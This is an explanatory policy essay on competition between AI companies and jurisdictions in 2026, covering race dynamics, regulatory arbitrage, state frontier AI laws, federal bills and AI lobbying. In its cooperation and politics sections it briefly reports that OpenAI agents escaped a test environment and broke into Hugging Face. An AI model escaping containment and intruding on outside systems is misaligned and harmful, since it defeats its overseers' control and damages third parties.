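On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could act alone.

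The signatories' comments collected in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) describe a race more often than free riding. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought AI laboratories were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Others set conditions, such as Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who wanted the option to slow down, but not while competitors continued to advance.

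Signing demanded little of these people, and those who disagreed had no reason to comment. Nearly half of the 1,134 people who had signed on the first day worked at Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that many insiders feel caught in a race, but it does not show that their companies would stop if the others did.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The race models would predict this, since giving evaluators access slows a company little, while adopting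 a slower pace could lose it the lead.

In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits, but it still rejected a full stop. The essay also describes a force that rewards caution, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This could spread practices that attract staff or customers, but it is less likely to spread a slower pace. Amodei concedes that it works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up the whole field.

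According to Bueno de Mesquita, AI companies appeal for common rules because such rules would relieve them of the pressure to cut safety. A rival explanation is that leading companies want rules that protect their lead, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is currently winning.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In 2019, Askell and colleagues named five factors that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on responsible development. By 2026, companies had provided some evidence about each factor.

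Cooperation is easier when everyone gains a lot from it, a condition called shared upside. There are good signs that AI developers meet this condition. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

Trust is much weaker. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories want a neutral party to verify any slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. But rivals can hardly rely on that promise if OpenAI decides which projects qualify. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits. Audits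 could build some trust, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

A company also needs low exposure, meaning it would lose little if it cooperated and others did not. Exposure is high for a long slowdown, because investors have staked enormous sums on growth, but seems manageable for a short one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that, according to Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

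The hardest factor to judge is low advantage, which means that a company would gain little by neglecting safety while its rivals did not. Askell and colleagues allowed that the first company to market may have no lasting advantage, in which case the pressure to neglect safety would be weaker. An article in Lawfare argues that this is true of AI, because rivals quickly copy new methods and few AI products become more valuable as more people use them. But AI now helps to build its successors, which might allow a small lead to grow. Companies act as if the advantage were large, and this can sustain a race even if they are wrong. This is why Askell and colleagues wanted to correct misconceptions about how AI develops.

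The last factor is shared downside, which means that everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates. The Hugging Face break-in made such a loss easier to imagine. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Fear of a shared loss may not slow developers down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger makes an all-out race unsustainable, because a leader that pauses makes itself safer straight away. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that when there are many competitors, firms may race towards something they expect to harm them.

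## Regulatory arbitrage and races to the bottom between jurisdictions

A law that bound every developer would relieve them of the pressure to take less care than their rivals. But most laws apply in only one jurisdiction, such as a country or an American state, and governments compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue. A developer that dislikes a rule may be able to move somewhere without it. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, a term that also covers companies that stay where they are but arrange their affairs on paper so that weaker rules apply. If governments respond by weakening their rules one after another, the result is a race to the bottom.

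### How one government undercuts another

A race to the bottom begins with a rule that costs companies money, such as a duty to test models for several months before release. A company moves away or threatens to. The government fears losing jobs and taxes, so it weakens or delays the rule. Its neighbours now look strict and come under the same pressure.

Suppose two states each have 10 units of AI industry, and each unit is worth 1 in wages and taxes to the state that hosts it. Under lax rules, each unit also causes an expected harm of 0.3 to each state, because an accident in one can spread to the other. Strict rules prevent this harm. If only one state is strict, 6 of its 10 units move to the other.

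| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets −0.8, B gets 11.2 |
| **State A is lax** | A gets 11.2, B gets −0.8 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If one state is lax and its neighbour is strict, the lax state gets 16 units of industry, the strict state gets 4, and each suffers a harm of 4.8. Each state does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 units net of harm, when they could have had 10 each if both had been strict.

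This result depends on how much industry would move. If fewer than about 2.3 of the 10 units would leave, each state does best by being strict even when its neighbour is lax. Between 2.3 and 4.3, each prefers to match the other, so each mainly needs assurance that the other will be strict. Above 4.3, each gains by undercutting a strict neighbour. Governments rarely know which case they are in, which gives companies a reason to exaggerate how ready they are to leave, since a threat can weaken a rule as effectively as a real departure if the government believes it.

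Small states have the most to gain from undercutting other states' rules. A state with one unit of industry would gain on balance if lax rules attracted even half a unit from elsewhere, because it has so little industry of its own to put at risk.

### Rules that follow the customer

A government can avoid much of this problem by applying its rule to sales instead of to where companies build their models. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $500 million a year from American customers. Its home state introduces a safety rule that would cost it $40 million a year, while moving would cost the equivalent of $15 million a year. If the rule applies to companies that build models in the state, the developer saves $25 million a year by leaving.

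If a state's rule applies to anyone who sells there, a developer saves nothing by moving. It can escape the rule only by giving up the state's customers. If those customers bring in 60 million a year, the developer will comply, and so will out-of-state competitors that earn as much from them. If they bring in only 25 million, the developer will stop selling to them.

States with small markets can keep developers from leaving by adopting the same rules. If a developer earns 200 million from three states that accept the same set of tests, it will pay 40 million once to keep all three, including the one worth 25 million. If each state required different tests, at 40 million per state, the developer would drop the smallest.

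The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in 1995, using car exhausts as an example. California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers met them to keep selling to the state's drivers. Other states and eventually Congress then raised their own standards. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European Union's similar influence on companies worldwide the "Brussels effect". She argued that it requires a large market, regulators who are able and willing to set strict rules, and a target that cannot move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to vary their products.

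That last condition is the most interesting one for AI. If the developer in the example could apply the tests to its worldwide business for 55 million, it would do so rather than spend 65 million (40 million on the state and 25 million on maintaining a separate model for it). If the separate model cost only 5 million to maintain, the developer would keep two models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to confine to one market because a company usually sells the same underlying model everywhere. It can much more easily add a warning label or remove a feature in one region alone. Rules about how companies develop a model should therefore spread further than rules about how it appears to users.

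However, rules about sales don't cover a developer that has no customers in the jurisdiction, and they may apply too late if a company uses a dangerous model internally for months before selling it.

### What happened with pollution and taxes

Economists have spent decades looking for pollution havens, places where weak environmental rules attract dirty industries. In 1995 Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence and found little sign that strict rules had damaged competitiveness. Many early studies compared different places at one time, which made it hard to separate the effect of a rule from the other things that attract industry.

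Later work followed the same places over time and found clearer effects. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that over 15 years, American counties subject to stricter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules affect where companies produce, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy, but the effects are small compared with those of factors such as transport costs and the supply of workers.

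The evidence for a race is stronger in corporate taxation. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that governments cut their rates in response to cuts elsewhere, but only among countries that let capital cross their borders freely. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies shifted more than a third of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens, often without moving any factories or staff.

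AI development resembles both cases. Researchers and investors cluster in a few cities, so a company that leaves loses a great deal, as a factory would if it moved away from its suppliers. But a developer can train a model on rented chips in another country while its researchers stay at home. A rule that applied only where the chips are would be almost as easy to avoid as a tax on accounting profits.

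### Threats and moves by AI companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin.

OpenAI made a similar argument in August 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The company warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He noted how many leading AI companies were based in California, but his main objection was that the bill targeted the size of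 models rather than how people used them. It is impossible to tell how much the warning influenced him. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after Newsom signed a milder law a year later.

Companies have more often carried out threats to withhold products. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing competition rules, and released them there in 2025. Also in 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both cases show that a company may decide selling in Europe isn't worth the trouble, at least for a while. But the disputes were mostly about competition and privacy, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a safety rule.

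Governments also restrict releases themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A foreign government can hardly use access to its market to influence a company whose home government forbids it to sell there.

Policy does affect where data centres are built, but mainly through tax and the supply of electricity. More than thirty American states exempt them from sales tax. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies that used the state's exemption would not have come without it. Elon Musk's company xAI came closer to regulatory arbitrage when it built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and placed gas turbines for it just across the border in Mississippi, where regulators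 let it run them temporarily without an air permit. The Mississippi site had also housed a power station, so the lighter rule may not have been the main attraction. In both examples governments competed over tax or pollution, not over rules about the safety of AI models.

Competition for investment has most clearly affected AI rules when governments acted on the fear that companies would leave, before any had done so. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the UK government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment. It adds that France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

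### The European timetable

The EU later delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation gave most of these systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. The deadline for the rest is August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

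Chatham House attributes the EU's wider shift from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and a wish not to hold back growth. That looks like a race to the bottom in progress, but the same package of amendments also made one part of the law stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act* reports that the package added a ban, effective in December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, which would have been a reason for delay even without foreign competition.

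The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act regulates too much, that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). If she is right, the delay did too little to fix a bad rule. The dispute matters less for frontier AI, because the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

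Chatham House also judges that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", because many governments that might have copied the EU have turned elsewhere. The EU has had more success with companies. Most major ones agreed to follow its code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary but helps them show that they comply with the Act.

### American law in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents.

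| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Usual deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Optional, on the same terms | Compulsory every year |

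The Illinois law comes closest to setting a condition for market access. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which such a company could easily afford. Breaking its own safety framework could cost it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

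Illinois alone is a small market, but lawmakers estimate that the three states together make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, as reported in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. They concluded that the laws created a national standard in practice. These lawmakers were promoting the bill, but their logic is the same as in the example of three states with matching tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. An OpenAI representative told state senators that the company preferred federal rules but welcomed "aligned frameworks" among the three states.

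Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought these could include all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but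 judged it worse than nothing because it overrode so much state law. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

By early December, Congress was considering three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

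- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the regulator make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

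One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A strict federal minimum would prevent states from undercutting one another with lax rules. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would instead hold every state to the low standard that competition between them would have produced.

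In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the three state laws into a national one and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could switch off the state laws quickly, whereas federal evaluators would need years to develop their methods. In the meantime, neither system would work properly. The Illinois law guards against part of this problem by letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, including on audits.

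None of the federal proposals is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committees in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Whether the states have raised or lowered one another's standards

The legal minimum for AI developers has risen since 2025. California required frameworks and incident reports, New York shortened the deadline for those reports, and Illinois also required audits. No state has repealed its law to attract developers.

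The most ambitious proposals have disappeared. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, and CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a move from liability towards transparency after the veto of SB 1047. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York dropped its own after negotiations that industry strongly influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

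The states have therefore converged on a moderate standard from both directions, partly because the laws mostly require what leading companies already did. Publishing a framework and hiring an auditor cost very little compared with what these companies spend on computing power. Even the Illinois auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework, which could be a poor one. A state that tried to limit the pace of development would cost companies far more, and might face far more serious threats to leave.

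It is also hard to say how much the states influenced one another. Illinois legislators modelled their bill on the two earlier laws, which is good evidence of influence. But they passed it after the announcement of Mythos had alarmed many politicians, and they might have demanded audits anyway.

### When competition between governments helps

Some economists welcome competition between jurisdictions. In 1956 Charles Tiebout argued that if people can move freely, they will choose the places whose mix of taxes and services suits them best, which shows governments what they want. Governments can learn from companies' departures too. If a state's rule is expensive and prevents no harm, losing companies gives the government a reason to repeal it. Critics of SB 1047 objected that it defined the models it covered partly by the computing power used to train them, so it might eventually cover ordinary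 systems while missing dangerous smaller ones. A state with a better definition could have shown California how to fix this.

Competition also allows experiments. Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country. CSIS applies this idea to AI, arguing that federal legislators should learn from the states' attempts instead of treating them as an obstacle.

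Whether this works depends largely on where the harm falls. In the game between two states, every lax unit of industry did 0.3 of harm to each state. If the host state suffered the whole 0.6, it would get 6.4 from undercutting a strict neighbour and 10 from staying strict, so neither state would start a race. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab made a more general version of this argument in 1988, finding that local governments competing for investment can choose efficient environmental standards if pollution stays within their borders and they don't depend on taxing capital.

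For AI, the argument applies best to local matters such as noise from data centres or the use of chatbots in a state's schools. It fails for catastrophic risks, because a state that hosts a careless developer keeps the jobs while the danger spreads to everyone. Hosting such a developer also breaks Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment should not endanger the rest of the country.

States can still learn from one another how much audits cost and how useful incident reports are, because those results appear within a few years and mistakes are reversible. They cannot compare how well their laws prevent catastrophes, which should be too rare for such a comparison. Even the useful comparisons will be slow. Illinois, for example, does not have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2029.

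## Concentrated costs, diffuse beneficiaries and political inaction

Even a government that did not fear losing AI companies might not pass a rule that most of its voters wanted. Each company would lose a lot from the rule and would fight it, while each voter would gain a little and might barely notice.

Olson argued that small groups find it easier to act together. An industry with a handful of firms can keep lobbyists in the capital, while consumers and taxpayers, whom Olson called "forgotten groups", usually have nobody there. An organised minority can therefore beat a majority even when everyone can vote and nobody takes a bribe.

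### Wilson's four types of politics

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: labour law, which sets unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: safety rules for cars |
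| **Many people pay** | Client politics: import quotas that raise the price of sugar | Majoritarian politics: state pensions |

In client politics, the people who benefit from a policy organise, and those who bear its burden hardly notice. In entrepreneurial politics, the people who would bear the burden organise against the policy, so it passes only if someone makes the wider public, who would benefit, care about it. Wilson called such a person a political entrepreneur.

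Common minimum standards for AI and restraint in pace both belong under entrepreneurial politics. Restraint is harder to pass because it would cost developers more and would also hurt chipmakers and investors. Safety research and response capacity are mostly majoritarian if general taxation pays for them. They also attract some client politics because the laboratories and contractors that would receive the money have a reason to lobby for it. This lobbying makes them easier to pass but may distort how governments spend the money.

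Policies that help society adapt could fall under several types of politics. A retraining scheme that all taxpayers fund is majoritarian, but a tax on AI profits would meet organised opposition from AI companies. A law to override state AI rules would be client politics, because developers would save money while everyone else bore a slightly higher risk.

Mengesha expects companies to resist costly rules on emergency preparation unless the rules seem fair, have a sound technical basis and apply equally to their competitors.

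### What each side would spend on lobbying

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms 1 billion dollars each and give 300 million people a benefit worth 50 dollars each. The public would gain 15 billion dollars and the firms would lose 5 billion, so the rule would be well worth having.

Assume that the rule's chance of passing depends on how much each side campaigns. Public sympathy gives its supporters a head start worth 10 million dollars of campaigning. If citizens add C million and the firms spend F million, the chance is:

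P = (10 + C) / (10 + C + F)

A firm that considers only its own costs keeps spending until another dollar saves it just one dollar on average. If citizens spend nothing, the firms reach that point when they have spent 90 million dollars in total, and the rule has a 10 per cent chance.

A citizen who then gave 1 dollar would raise the chance by about nine billionths. That increase is worth 135 dollars to all 300 million people together but less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to the giver, so a citizen who counts only personal gain gives nothing. Even the time spent reading about the rule would be worth more than the citizen could gain from it.

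The table shows what would happen if either side could act as a single body.

| Who acts together | Firms spend (millions) | Citizens spend (millions) | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $90 | $0 | 10% |
| Only the firms | $214 | $0 | 4% |
| Only the citizens | $59 | $869 | 94% |
| Both sides | $938 | $2,803 | 75% |

The firms also free ride on one another, so they spend less than half as much separately as they would together. But free riding hurts them far less than the public. If citizens acted together, each would pay only about $2.90 to raise the chance from 10 to 94 per cent.

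Delay makes the rule harder to pass. If the industry grew until the rule cost each firm 10 billion dollars, the firms would spend about 306 million dollars opposing it, and its chance of passing would fall to 3 per cent.

A rich donor who valued other people's gains at a hundredth of their worth would give about 7 million dollars. The firms would spend more in response, so the chance would rise only to 13 per cent.

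The numbers are invented, and the formula treats influence as proportional to spending. It also leaves out voting, the easiest action citizens can take. Votes could outweigh any amount of lobbying if enough people based theirs on this one rule.

### Beneficiaries without votes and harms that never happen

Many of the people AI rules would protect cannot vote on them. If an American rule lowered the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, most of the beneficiaries would live abroad. They cannot vote in American elections, and federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American campaigns. People not yet born can do even less. In the example, another billion beneficiaries overseas would make the rule far more valuable without changing any figure in the table.

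Successful prevention is also hard to see. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that might misread the new year's date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Whether or not they were right, the repair engineers could not point to any failures they had prevented.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that voters in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Politicians may likewise get less credit for preventing an AI disaster than for responding well to one.

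### Lobbying and election money in 2026

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about 7.5 million dollars on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent 5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These sums cover all the companies' lobbying, including on subjects such as chip exports and government contracts. They are also tiny for companies of this size. The first three companies' total was less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in that quarter.

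Far more money went into the midterm elections. AI developers and investors donated more than 180 million dollars, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By election day, AI super PACs had spent 79 million dollars across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

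The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has substantial backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation.

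The networks then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest of these, committees linked to Leading the Future spent 4.8 million dollars on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

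Committees can advertise high success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of a cryptocurrency network that won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. According to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

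These defeats are weak evidence of a revolt against AI money. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republicans with AI backing might have lost even without it. Donors may also support safe-seat candidates for reasons other than winning elections, since a grateful member of Congress can help a company for years.

### What voters want and what they vote on

Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 per cent in favour of more, including 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans, and 12 per cent in favour of less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

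Few voters, however, based their votes on AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, in whose post-election survey AI ranked last among the issues that decided people's votes, at 1 per cent. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

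This gap weakens the majority's influence. If the voters who cared most about AI divided as the whole public did in Navigator's survey, a candidate who favoured regulation would gain 0.66 per cent of the electorate and lose 0.12 per cent. That net gain of about half a percentage point would matter only in a very close race. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans thought either party handled AI better, so voters who cared about the issue had no obvious party to choose.

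Voters had much more effect when they voted directly on data centres. On the day of the midterms, the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Wilson's scheme helps to explain why. The noise, water use and possibly higher electricity bills are concentrated on a data centre's neighbours, so they have a reason to organise. A ballot measure also separates the issue from all others, so people who would never choose a senator because of AI can still vote against a data centre.

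General unease about AI probably contributed too. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. But these votes do little to reduce structural risk, because a developer can build the same data centre in another county and train the same model there.

### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

California's SB 1047 shows how far a bill with diffuse beneficiaries can advance and where it may be stopped. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm.

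OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Its supporters included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union, and Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company. Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

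The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the amended version by about three to one. These votes fit the theory poorly, since most of the industry had lobbied against the bill. The companies did better with the governor, whose veto stopped it. They needed to persuade only one person, which is much easier than persuading a legislature.

Polls gave Governor Gavin Newsom little guidance. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70 per cent of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 per cent in support and 46 per cent against. The gap suggests that most people had not heard of the bill and were reacting to how the pollsters described it.

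After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener built SB 53 around similar measures and left out the liability provisions that had alarmed developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, Newsom signed it, and New York and Illinois followed with related laws.

The sequence broadly fits the theory, because regulation passed once it became cheap for the companies. However, industry power alone does not explain why Wiener could return within a year and succeed, or why Illinois then added compulsory audits.

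### How diffuse interests have won

Political scientists disagree about how often majorities lose. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the views of the rich and of organised groups. Alexander Branham and colleagues (2017) replied that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 per cent of these questions. When they disagreed, the rich had a modest advantage, getting their way 53 per cent of the time. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins on subjects voters ignore but loses much of its advantage when they pay attention.

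A political entrepreneur can attract that attention. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a car safety law a few months later. Nader needed very little money, because the scandal made journalists eager to cover him.

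Visible disasters can do the same. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug regulation was in trouble in 1962 when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US drug regulator, had refused to approve the drug. Congress passed a stronger bill unanimously that October. In this case Americans could see what prevention had achieved, because the harm had happened in other countries.

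Industries can also divide over regulation. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, announced in 1986 that it would support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The next year, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, many of whose beneficiaries had not yet been born.

### Which of these routes opened in 2026

All three routes were partly open in 2026. Bores and Wiener acted as political entrepreneurs, and so did employees who resigned from AI companies and warned the public. Their warnings spread widely because of a visible failure, the break-in at Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, explains that this and similar episodes made people more willing to believe that developers could lose control of AI. Politicians had previously talked mostly about data centres, jobs and children's mental health.

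The break-in was a much weaker shock than thalidomide, though, because there were no injured children for the public to picture. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect that governments won't accept expensive precautions before harmful incidents occur. Waiting for such an incident is a poor strategy if the first serious one could be catastrophic.

The division within the industry was the most important of the three. In the lobbying example, nobody pays to represent the public, but in 2026 Anthropic did so on a large scale. Olson's argument and the example's invented numbers give no reason to expect this. Altman, whose colleague Brockman was funding the other side, told Fortune that he would accept financial losses for safety.

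Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals by early December. The election's effect will be clearer after the new members take their seats in January. But the main funder on the public's side was itself an AI company, and critics have questioned what it wants in return.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would harm startups. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, turns regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual purpose of regulation.

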